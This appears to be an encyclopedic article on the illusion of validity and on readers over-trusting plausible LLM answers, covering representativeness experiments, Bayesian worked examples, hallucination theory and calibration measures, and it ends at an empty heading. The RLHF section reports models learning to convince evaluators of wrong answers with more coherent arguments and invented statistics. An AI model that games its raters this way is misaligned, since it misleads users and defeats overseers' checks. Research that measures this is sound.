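# The illusion of validity in language model outputs and over-trust in plausible AI reminders

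## What the illusion of validity is

The illusion of validity is a cognitive bias in which a person feels confident in a judgement because the evidence is consistent, even though that kind of evidence predicts the truth poorly. The word "validity" comes from psychological testing, where a test is valid to the extent that its scores predict the outcome of interest. This is unrelated to validity in logic, where an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises.

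Psychologists first studied the illusion of validity in people who had to forecast how a student or a recruit would turn out. The illusion has since become relevant to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, which produce fluent and coherent text whether or not it is true. A reader who has not checked an answer can judge it only by how likely it seems to be true, and may mistake an answer that sounds right for one that is right. Drivers of partly automated cars face a related difficulty with reminders, which are unrequested prompts to notice or do something, because a reminder can sound sensible and still be wrong.

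### Predicting by fit

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1973) proposed in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people predict by choosing the outcome that most resembles the evidence, a shortcut they called representativeness. Resemblance is often a decent guide, but a good prediction also depends on how common each outcome is (its base rate) and how reliable the evidence is, neither of which changes the resemblance.

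In their best-known experiment, people read a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W., an intelligent and tidy man with a dull writing style and a weakness for corny puns. One group of 65 ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. A separate group, 114 graduate students of psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) A third group estimated how many students each field had, and those estimates correlated −0.65 with the likelihood rankings. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the third group estimated that humanities and education together had about three times as many students.

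The students did so even though they had little confidence in the evidence. The sketch supposedly came from projective tests, in which a psychologist infers someone's personality from their responses to ambiguous material. The students' median guess was that predictions of a person's field based on such tests are right 23% of the time.

In another experiment, people made much less use of base rates than they should have. Everyone read the same short descriptions of men, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. For one group the pool held 30 engineers, for the other 70. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a man is an engineer are the odds before reading his description multiplied by a factor for how strongly the description favours engineers. That factor is the same for both groups, so the second group's odds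 should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times the first group's. Where the first group answered 50%, the second should have answered about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

One of the descriptions, of a man called Dick, contained no hint of his profession. The right answers were therefore 30% for one group and 70% for the other, but the median answer in both groups was 50%. People who had no description correctly answered 30% and 70%, so the uninformative description made people's answers less accurate.

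Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people are confident in a prediction to the degree that it fits the evidence better than the alternatives do. For example, people predict a B average more confidently from two B grades than from an A and a C, which point to the same average less neatly. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) defined the illusion of validity as the unwarranted confidence that a good fit produces. In their example, people who read a description of a man that matches the stereotype of a librarian feel sure that he is one, even when the description is scanty or out of date.

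Tversky and Kahneman added that people have "little or no regard" for what limits their accuracy. One of the 1973 experiments suggests that this is slightly too strong as a claim about confidence. The experimenters told one group that students like themselves were right about 55% of the time when predicting from sketches of this kind, and told another group 27%. Average confidence in the first choice was 0.70 in the group told 55% and 0.56 in the group told 27%. The lower figure reduced confidence, but only to about twice the success rate people had been given. It did not change the predictions, which were no closer to the base rates than the other group's.

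These experiments are old, and their participants were mostly paid volunteers recruited through a student newspaper. Chan and Feldman have planned a new replication of the 1973 problems. In *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited* (2024), Peer Community in Registered Reports accepted their plan in principle, based on the method and not the results.

### The officer candidates

Kahneman had the term "illusion of validity" long before he had experiments on it. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) traces it to his military service in Israel in the 1950s, when his duties included assessing candidates for officer training. In one test, eight candidates who did not know one another, wearing numbered tags instead of insignia, had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high. Neither the men nor the log could touch the wall, and the log could not touch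 the ground. If anything went wrong, they had to start again.

Kahneman and a colleague watched which candidates took charge, which sulked when the group rejected their ideas, and which gave up. Their observations of any one man were usually consistent with each other, and this consistency led them to make confident forecasts, such as that one man would be a star or that another would never make it. Every few months they compared their forecasts with the judgements of commanders at the officer-training school. The forecasts were better than blind guesses, "but not by much". The two assessors accepted this result, yet felt just as sure about the next batch of candidates. This reminded Kahneman of visual illusions, which still look real to people who know they are illusions.

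The story is a recollection and comes without figures. Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper does have figures, from a separate exercise at the Israeli army's Officer Selection Board. Experienced officers there predicted the final training-school grades of more than 200 successful candidates. They knew of research putting the correlation between such predictions and the real grades at only about 0.2 to 0.4. With correlations that low, the best policy is to predict something close to the average for everyone, so that the predictions spread only 0.2 to 0.4 times as widely as the grades themselves. In fact the officers' predictions spread almost exactly as widely as the grades, except that they predicted too few failures. Knowing their own record had not made them cautious. (What they felt, the study did not measure.)

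*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested the same situation under more controlled conditions. In the study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grades for one semester. In one condition, the interviewee secretly answered at random in the second half of the interview, choosing yes or no by a rule based on the first letters of the question's last two words. No interview broke down. Interviewers rated on a four-point scale how much they agreed that they had learned something valuable for the prediction. Those who had received random answers averaged 3.31, compared with 3.00 for those who had received honest answers to the same kind of closed question and 3.12 for those who could ask whatever they liked. These differences were small enough to be chance, but interviewers believed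 they had learned something useful even when the answers in half the interview were random.

The interviews also seemed to make predictions less accurate. Predictions correlated 0.31 with the real grades after an interview and 0.61 without one. The student's earlier grades alone, which every interviewer had, correlated 0.65. This finding is less certain, because the first study had only seven semester grades to predict and the interview made almost no difference to accuracy in the second.

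Confident intuition can still be reliable. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman, a sceptic about expert judgement, and Gary Klein, a psychologist who had spent his career documenting its successes, agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation contains cues that predict the outcome and the person has had a fair chance to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could spot infected infants before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers fail the first condition. Kahneman's 2011 essay describes some 25 wealth advisers whose rankings in one year had an average correlation of 0.01 with their rankings in another. Kahneman and Klein could not find any feeling that lets people tell their reliable intuitions from their unreliable ones, and a stock picker's hunch can feel as solid as a nurse's.

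### Redundant evidence

The illusion is easiest to see where two pieces of evidence repeat each other, because a few lines of algebra then show what the second piece is worth. Suppose an admissions officer predicts grades from two aptitude tests. Each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the tests have a correlation of ρ with each other. Put all the scores on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. The tests are equally good, so the best linear prediction weights them equally and depends only on their sum. That sum has a covariance of 2r with grades and a variance of 2 + 2ρ. Its squared correlation with grades is therefore

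R² = (2r)² / (2 + 2ρ) = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

where R is the correlation between the best prediction and the actual grades. Take r = 0.4. If the tests are unrelated (ρ = 0), R² is 0.32 and R is about 0.57. If they largely measure the same thing (ρ = 0.8), R² is about 0.18 and R is about 0.42. One test alone would have given 0.40, so the near-duplicate adds almost nothing.

The trouble is that scores on tests of the same thing mostly agree, which makes a student seem easier to judge than one whose scores on unrelated tests conflict. Kahneman and Tversky told people that all the tests predicted college performance equally well, but that one pair was highly correlated and the other was not. They swapped the labels of the pairs for half the participants. People were more confident when predicting from the correlated pair, over the whole range of predicted grades. The difference was highly statistically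 significant (t = 4.80), though Kahneman and Tversky give no figure for its size.

Even within one pair of tests, agreement between a student's scores doesn't make a prediction based on them more accurate. In the standard linear model, the expected error is the same for a student with two middling scores as for a student with one high and one low. Kahneman and Tversky concede that the belief that consistent scores allow better predictions is compelling, and it may sometimes be correct, for instance if a student's scores are uneven because they were ill for half the year. The model includes no such effects, yet people are still more confident when the scores agree. People are also more confident when they predict a brilliant or disastrous result than a mediocre one, although extreme predictions tend to have the largest errors.

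Prose can be redundant in the same way. Five paragraphs that agree but all rely on the same mistaken date provide about as much evidence as five copies of one test.

### Neighbouring biases

Several other biases can lead a person to believe a wrong answer, and writers on AI often run them together with this one.

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy, whatever the cause. For example, someone is overconfident if they estimate a range for the length of each of ten rivers, say they are 90% sure of every range, and get only five right. The illusion of validity, in which a coherent story misleads someone, is one cause of overconfidence, but people can be overconfident without it.

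The fluency effect is closer to the illusion of validity. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a paper on using LLMs to simulate societies, describes it as treating ease of processing as a stand-in for truth. For example, a claim about the population of a distant city may seem a little truer in crisp black type than in pale grey. Ease of reading differs from coherence, since a smooth sentence can contradict the one before it and a tightly argued case can be slow to read. Kahneman does not strictly separate the two, and in the 2011 essay he attributes confidence both to the coherence of a story and to the ease with which it comes to mind. LLM text tends to be both coherent and easy to read, so an experimenter who wants to know which quality persuades readers has to vary them separately.

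The same 2025 paper proposes measuring the fallacy by the average plausibility that people assign to the reasoning behind invalid decisions, or E[S | V = 0], where S is the plausibility score and V is whether the decision is valid. The paper notes that a rater who gives high marks to everything scores as badly on this measure as one who is fooled. Telling them apart also requires ratings of valid decisions, to measure discrimination, which is how well a person separates right outputs from wrong ones.

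Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than other available information because it comes from a machine. A pilot shows automation bias if she shuts down an engine because a warning light indicates a fire, even though every gauge for that engine reads normal. The illusion of validity cannot explain her decision, because that illusion depends on pieces of information fitting together, and she relied on a single light.

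Anthropomorphism is the habit of treating a thing as though it had human thoughts and motives. For example, a man might not check a chatbot's legal citation because he feels the chatbot would be embarrassed to invent one. He might have doubted the same citation if he had found it on a plain search page.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers separate trust from reliance because two people can hold the same opinion of a system and use it quite differently. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will be right or helpful, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, which researchers measure by what people accept or do.

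How much people trust an LLM can differ from how much they rely on it. A translator might think an LLM translates contracts very well and give it six out of seven on a trust questionnaire, yet translate every line herself because her client forbids the use of AI. A clerk with forty letters to send by five o'clock might think poorly of the same system and still send whatever it produces.

Over-trust is believing a system is more reliable than it is, and over-reliance is accepting or acting on a wrong output. Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly. A user who believes the figure is 95% over-trusts it, even if every answer he receives one day happens to be right. Another user knows the figure is 80% but is too busy to check and accepts every answer. She doesn't over-trust the system, but she over-relies on it one time in five. A questionnaire about how reliable users think the system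 is would detect only the first user's error. The illusion of validity concerns confidence, so it bears most directly on over-trust. Whether over-trust leads to a wrong action depends on things like deadlines and how much effort checking takes.

### From forecasters to readers of LLM text

A large language model (LLM) is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers first train it to continue text. Given the start of a passage, the program assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and training adjusts the settings so that the one that actually came next receives a higher probability. To write an answer, the program selects a word or part of a word, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then usually train it further on human ratings of its answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Neither stage of training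 requires each sentence to be true, and an LLM can produce a baseless claim in orderly prose. Researchers call such claims hallucinations.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) applies this older psychology to LLM users. It argues that they assume an answer is right when it "sounds right", and cites Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article as part of its support. This extends the original idea, since the 1973 subjects misjudged their own predictions, while LLM users misjudge output they didn't produce.

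Kahneman and Klein's article partly closes the gap. They expected people to express judgements based on redundant and flimsy evidence too assertively, and listeners to believe those judgements more than they should. In that account, the speaker has the illusion first and passes it on by sounding confident. An LLM can sound confident without first having the illusion. Dana and colleagues' second study also partly closes the gap, because its participants only watched a random interview that someone else conducted and made sense of it much as the interviewers had. However, they then made their own predictions.

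The two settings also differ in what people know about accuracy. The psychology students who read about Tom W. had a low opinion of projective tests, and the Israeli assessors had seen their own results. Their confidence was called an illusion because it persisted despite correct information. LLM users seldom know how often the system is wrong on questions like theirs. Overconfident users may simply be misinformed about its reliability, and learning the error rate might be enough to correct them. To find the 1973 illusion in LLM users, an experimenter would have to tell them the error rate and then see whether their confidence still depended on the coherence of the answer. Some of the evidence in *Plausibility as Failure* concerns cues other than coherence. Phrases such as "I am sure" raise users' trust, and so does greater length, even in less accurate answers. These findings show that people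 respond to poor cues, but they would hold even if the answer contradicted itself.

Kahneman's forecasts at the wall were barely better than guesses, so almost any confidence in them was too much. LLMs, by contrast, answer many kinds of question correctly most of the time, so a user who believes a plausible answer to one of these will usually be right. How much of the user's confidence is illusory depends on whether wrong answers sound less plausible than right ones.

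## When a plausible answer is evidence of a true one

Critics of LLMs worry that the gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers has shrunk while people's reading habits have stayed the same. Their argument has four steps:

1. Readers treat plausibility as a sign of truth.
2. In human writing the sign carries some information, because people who write fluently and in detail about a subject tend to know something about it.
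3. LLM training weakens that link, so false answers sound nearly as good as true ones.
4. Readers who keep the old habit therefore trust LLM text too much.

### What sounding right is worth

Bayes' rule, which gave the right answers in the experiment with engineers and lawyers, also gives the value of a plausible answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(sounds right | right) / P(sounds right | wrong)

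The prior odds are the odds that an answer is right before the reader considers how it sounds. They are 9 to 1 for a source that answers 90% of such questions correctly. The fraction is the share of right answers that sound right divided by the share of wrong answers that sound right.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a source gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. If 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones sound right, then 810 right answers and 30 wrong ones sound right, and an answer that sounds right has a 96% chance of being right (810 out of 840). Suppose a second source is equally accurate, but 98% of its right answers and 93% of its wrong ones sound right. Then 882 right answers and 93 wrong ones sound right, and an answer that sounds right has a 90% chance of being right, almost the same as any other answer from that source. A reader who rejected every answer that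 sounded wrong would catch 70 of the first source's 100 errors and 7 of the second's.

If half of each source's answers are right, a plausible answer from the first source has a 75% chance of being right, and one from the second has a 51% chance. A reader who is used to the first source and trusts plausible answers from the second just as much will therefore be overconfident by about 24 percentage points. If 90% of the answers are right, the reader will be overconfident by only about 6 points.

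A source can be accurate and still have a ratio near 1. Suppose the first source's editors corrected the 70 errors that sounded wrong. Accuracy would rise to 97%, but every remaining error would sound right, so readers couldn't identify those errors by how they sound.

### Readers' habits and human writing

There is fairly good evidence that people judge text by how it sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier studies in which raters approved flawed LLM answers that were assertive, long or flattering. In *Plausibility as Failure*, people evaluated answers from several LLMs over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-formed but wrong answers pass.

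Judging an answer by its plausibility is partly a quick check against what the reader already knows. A reader who knows some chemistry, for example, will find a wrong formula implausible. This makes the habit fairly safe on familiar subjects. But people often ask an LLM about something because they don't know it, and then they have little to judge except the form of the answer.

The claim about human writing is harder to support. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a school exam can test someone's understanding of a concept with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku and write a good one can almost certainly recognise one too. An LLM might misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, in which case a few right answers would show much less. Readers make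 a similar inference when a few correct technical details convince them that an author knows the subject.

*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) compares texts by human experts, human non-experts and LLMs. It counts verbal markers of genuine care about evidence and markers that only perform such care. The experts' texts had the most genuine markers and the non-experts' texts had few of either kind, so readers could use genuine markers as a sign of expertise. LLM texts had about twice the density of performed markers as the human texts (0.114, against 0.057 for experts and 0.058 for non-experts). These counts don't show whether the statements in a text are true.

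People also bluff, as students do when they write confident exam answers they hardly believe, and sounding right was never strong evidence of truth in human writing. The argument only requires it to be stronger evidence there than in LLM text. That seems likely, because inventing convincing detail takes a person effort and getting caught is embarrassing. But none of these works measured how often true and false human statements sound right, so the ratio of 3 in the example above is not an estimate.

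### How next-word training produces plausible errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an LLM for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers had the requested format and nothing about them looked wrong, but all three were wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn.

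The first stage of training, in which the LLM learns to predict the next word, makes this kind of error likely. Training text contains a huge number of dates, so the LLM learns what a date looks like. But a particular person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all, and no pattern connects people's names to their birthdays.

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this by relating writing to sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random errors, and ask which are valid. An LLM can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the LLM gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

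err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the LLM's output that is wrong, err_sort is the share of the pile that the LLM sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of the LLM's output that clears the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

A birthday that never appears in the training text has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". An LLM with no information about the date might give all 366 responses the same probability, 1/366. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so it sorts every response as invalid and misclassifies the valid half of the examples. With err_sort = 1/2 and δ = 0, at least 1 − 2/364, or 99%, of its answers must be wrong. An LLM that always produced "I don't know" would avoid the bound because its δ would be large,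 but the usual training pushes δ towards zero.

For facts without a pattern, the error rate after this stage should be roughly equal to or higher than the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the LLM should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so training removes the mistakes that a reader would notice. It leaves mistakes about one-off facts, which a reader can't notice without looking them up. The theory starts from a set of plausible statements and shows that some of the LLM's output will be false, but it doesn't measure how convincing the false statements are. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors, and the errors in real training text would make the problem worse. *Innovation* (2026) points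 out another limit, this one in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that the theory extends. That framework defines a "fact" as whatever the source documents contain, so an LLM trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks.

The best objection to this part of the argument is that next-word training is only one stage in making an LLM. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "just autocomplete" among the misconceptions. After that stage, developers train an LLM further and often connect it to search engines, databases and programs that can check its work. Lin criticises the Association for Psychological Science, a scholarly society and publisher, for warning that LLMs can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", as if the two were opposed. Where the training text covers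 a subject well, the most probable continuation is usually true. Kalai and colleagues reject the autocomplete explanation too, because human speakers also produce one word at a time. Next-word training still weakens the link between plausibility and truth, but mainly where the training text has little on the subject and the system doesn't look the answer up.

### How tests and ratings reward convincing answers

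Kalai and colleagues agree that later training removes many of these errors, but they argue that the rest persist partly because of how developers grade LLMs. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A later article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

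Training on human ratings can also reward convincing wrong answers, if raters can't tell them from right ones. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict people's ratings, and developers adjust the LLM to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. Their models were small and are now old, so their numbers can't be taken as estimates for current systems. In one task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of the same task and one on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare the replies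 of two LLMs. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembles how their evaluators checked code.

They then sampled 250 questions for each task and showed people outputs from before and after this training. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each one and could read the passage. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each one and could run the code.

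| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. When the reward was based on judgements of the same task, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random.

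The change in the arguments is especially relevant to the illusion of validity because they became more coherent but no more true. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending option A and end by defending option B. After RLHF, the arguments tended to defend one option throughout, and some cited invented statistics.

The evaluators weren't simply trying less hard with the later version. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on the later version's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning itself wasn't the cause. However, the result does depend on hurried readers. The passages averaged about 5,000 words or parts of words, too much to read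 carefully in three minutes. Evaluators with an hour might have caught many of the errors, though many users don't spend that long.

### Factual errors in current models

LLMs have since become more accurate. The latest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, which implies that it answered about 22% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. In April, on an earlier set of questions, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, with 57% right and a net score of 20, which implies that about 37% of its answers were wrong. The improvement is not due to an easier test, because the new version dropped questions that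 had become too easy.

Models vary widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they do not have the right one. The figures imply a rate of about 70% for Claude Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis reports 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest in the ranking. A low rate alone does not prove that a model knows much. In September the lowest rate on the test, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a far smaller model than the leaders. But if a model usually declines to answer when it does not know, then getting an answer from it is evidence that the answer is right, regardless of how plausible it sounds. Developers can therefore partly make up for the weak link between plausibility and truth.

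The test's questions are hard by design, so people with everyday questions should see fewer errors. The test also gives only the prior odds, and only for one kind of question. Bayes' rule needs the likelihood ratio too, and finding it would require measuring how often the wrong answers sound right to readers.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

If an LLM is right nine times out of ten, it may seem reasonable to believe it without any argument about plausibility. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes LLMs as reliable transmitters of information that people have already reasoned about, although LLMs have no access to the reasons. On this view, a user can rely on an LLM somewhat as a cook relies on an oven thermometer, without needing a justification for the reading.

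A user who knows that the system is right 90% of the time on questions like hers should be about 90% sure of each answer. She can be 96% sure of a detailed, well-organised answer only if right answers have those qualities more often than wrong ones.

Trust based on average accuracy can also be misplaced when the average covers different kinds of questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an LLM answers 800 questions about well-known facts with 99% accuracy and 200 about obscure ones with 54% accuracy. It gets 900 of the 1,000 right, or 90%. A user who applies that 90% to the founding date of a small town's library is far too confident, and she may not be able to tell from the prose that the answer belongs to the less accurate group. Telling her the accuracy for obscure facts would correct this mistake.

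The argument's conclusion would also not follow if readers change their habits, as they may. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within seconds that a plausible answer was wrong, and may soon stop trusting code just because it looks right, but someone who asks about medieval trade routes may never find out that an answer was wrong. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for reliable intuition apply here: a cue that predicts the outcome, and a chance to learn that cue. If wrong answers sound almost as good as right ones, practice can't make a reader good at telling them apart by how they sound, and can at most teach the reader to stop trying.

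### Why an explanation from the same model adds little

Users often look for reassurance in the explanation that comes with an answer, or ask the LLM to confirm the answer, but neither is an independent check. An LLM generates each word based on the text so far, including its own answer, so an explanation that follows a wrong date will tend to support that date. Similarly, when the two aptitude tests that measure the same thing agree, people become more confident but gain almost no information.

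Under Bayes' rule, a plausible explanation multiplies the odds that a plausible answer is right by a ratio. This ratio is how often the explanation sounds right when a plausible answer is right, divided by how often it sounds right when a plausible answer is wrong. If the LLM can explain any answer equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and treats an answer, an explanation and a restatement as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a hypothetical ratio of 3. She ends up with odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. If the explanation and restatement add no evidence, the correct probability is 75%.

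*Understanding Understanding* (2024) takes a more favourable view of explanations, arguing that an answer with an explanation in effect answers many similar questions the user could have asked. For example, a worked solution to one equation shows how the LLM would solve others of the same type. This gives a careful reader more places to find a mistake, and an explanation that survives real checking, rather than merely reading well, is good evidence.

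Asking again in a fresh conversation is also different from asking for confirmation. The three attempts at Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, which exposed the first as a guess. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues had four LLMs answer each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, independently. The same LLM then judged whether the two answers were consistent, and if they weren't, it gave no answer. The scores that they report imply these shares of right and wrong answers:

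| Model | One answer: right | One answer: wrong | After the check: right | After the check: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Answers were more likely to be right when separate attempts agreed. Of the answers Gemini 3 Pro gave, about 72% were right without this check and 87% with it. But the attempts were not fully independent. If each error had been a random pick from many possible wrong answers, almost no pair of wrong answers would have matched, yet about a third of the errors survived the check for three of the models and about two-thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. An LLM can repeat the same mistake in separate conversations, and some of the surviving errors may come from the judging step, which used the same LLM.

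### Recent names for the problem

Several works from 2025 and 2026 have named this problem. They disagree about what it is, and most offer concepts without new data.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) places the fault in the output. If a system without access to tracking data writes "Your package arrives Tuesday", its assertion is stronger than its evidence. The paper attributes such sentences to training incentives, and its argument requires no claim about intentions or readers. In *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) place the fault mainly in the reader. They describe three traps: mistaking a description for reality, mistaking intuition for reasoning, and mistaking agreement for correctness. Their framework is meant for diagnosing misunderstandings, and its evidence comes from other people's experiments.

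*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausibility takes the place of evaluation. Users who accept an answer without judging it have epistemia whether the answer is true or false. A perfectly calibrated user could therefore have it, and comparing confidence with accuracy would not detect it. This makes epistemia a different problem from the illusion of validity. It is also less obviously harmful, since people accept train times and dictionary definitions without judging them too. The paper's answer to this objection is that LLMs have no internal means of checking what they produce, but that is harder to defend for a product that searches for sources and runs tests.

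*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) examines the risk that an academic institution may accept a polished LLM text as an established interpretation when the public record of how the text came about doesn't support that status. This could happen without anyone being deceived, even if every reader knew exactly how LLMs work, so "interpretive illusion" would be a misleading name for the problem. The paper analyses the standing of texts and explicitly does not measure what anyone believes.

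*Plausibility as Failure* is the one paper based on observations of people judging LLM answers. Its evaluators often conflated criteria they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness, relevance and consistency, as one would expect if a general impression of quality was driving all the scores. But the cause is hard to identify because each round changed both the tasks and the scoring method. The growing reliance on surface cues could have come from denser tasks, different scoring sheets or tired evaluators.

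## How accurate answers and explanations seem, and how accurate they are

Only experiments can show how much more often right answers sound right than wrong ones do. The experimenter knows which answers are right, shows the answers to people who don't know, and records which ones they believe or accept. Wen and colleagues did this to compare LLMs before and after training on ratings. Two other studies looked more closely at how people judge ordinary answers and explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people how likely each answer was to be right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati asked people to accept or reject each answer, and varied the explanation that came with it.

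### Measuring over-trust

If a user is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and 80 of them are right, her confidence is perfectly calibrated. To measure how far people fall short of this, researchers group judgements by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and average the differences. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

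ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |conf_g − acc_g|

Here n_g is the number of judgements in group g, N is the total number, conf_g is the group's average confidence and acc_g is the share of its answers that were right. Suppose a user is 95% sure of half the answers he reads, of which 60% are right, and 70% sure of the other half, of which 50% are right. His ECE is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.275. Both too much doubt and too much confidence raise the ECE, so a high ECE alone does not prove over-trust.

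An LLM assigns a probability to each possible answer, which is a measure of its confidence, but chatbots do not normally display it. The calibration gap is the difference between the expected calibration error of the people who read the answers and that of the LLM that generated them.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A person who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The discrimination gap is the LLM's AUC minus the readers' AUC.

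A person can do well on ECE and badly on AUC. A user who reports 55% confidence in every answer from a system that is right 55% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUC of 0.5, so his ratings would not help anyone find an error.

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* proposes 1 − AUC as a score for the fluency fallacy, with AUC calculated from plausibility ratings of valid and invalid decisions. A score of 0.5 means that plausibility carries no information about validity, and a score above 0.5 means that invalid decisions tend to sound more plausible than valid ones. A rater who gives every decision the same high rating gets 0.5, so the score distinguishes this rater from one who prefers invalid decisions, which the average plausibility of invalid decisions can't do. But AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. A rater who is 98% sure that each invalid decision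 is valid and 99% sure that each valid one is would get a perfect score of 0 despite being badly overconfident.

When people only accept or reject answers, two numbers describe their behaviour: the share of right answers they accept (r) and the share of wrong answers they accept (w). Palod and colleagues add a measure called false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a fraction p of the system's answers are right, then

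false trust = (1 − p)w / (pr + (1 − p)w)

The table gives these measures for four hypothetical users.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust if half the answers are right | False trust if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Judges fairly well | 80% | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Rejects almost everything | 20% | 2% | 9% | 1% |

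The user who accepts everything gets a perfect score on right answers and the worst possible score on wrong ones. When he switches to a better system, his false trust drops from 50% to 10%, even though he still accepts everything. The user who rejects almost everything has the lowest false trust, but she also rejects four-fifths of the right answers. False trust is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the system was and how many right answers people accepted.

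Yes-or-no judgements also have an AUC, equal to (1 + r − w)/2. For the four users it is 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.59. If half the answers are right, the AUC is also the share of judgements that are correct, which makes the two studies comparable.

### How confident people are in default answers

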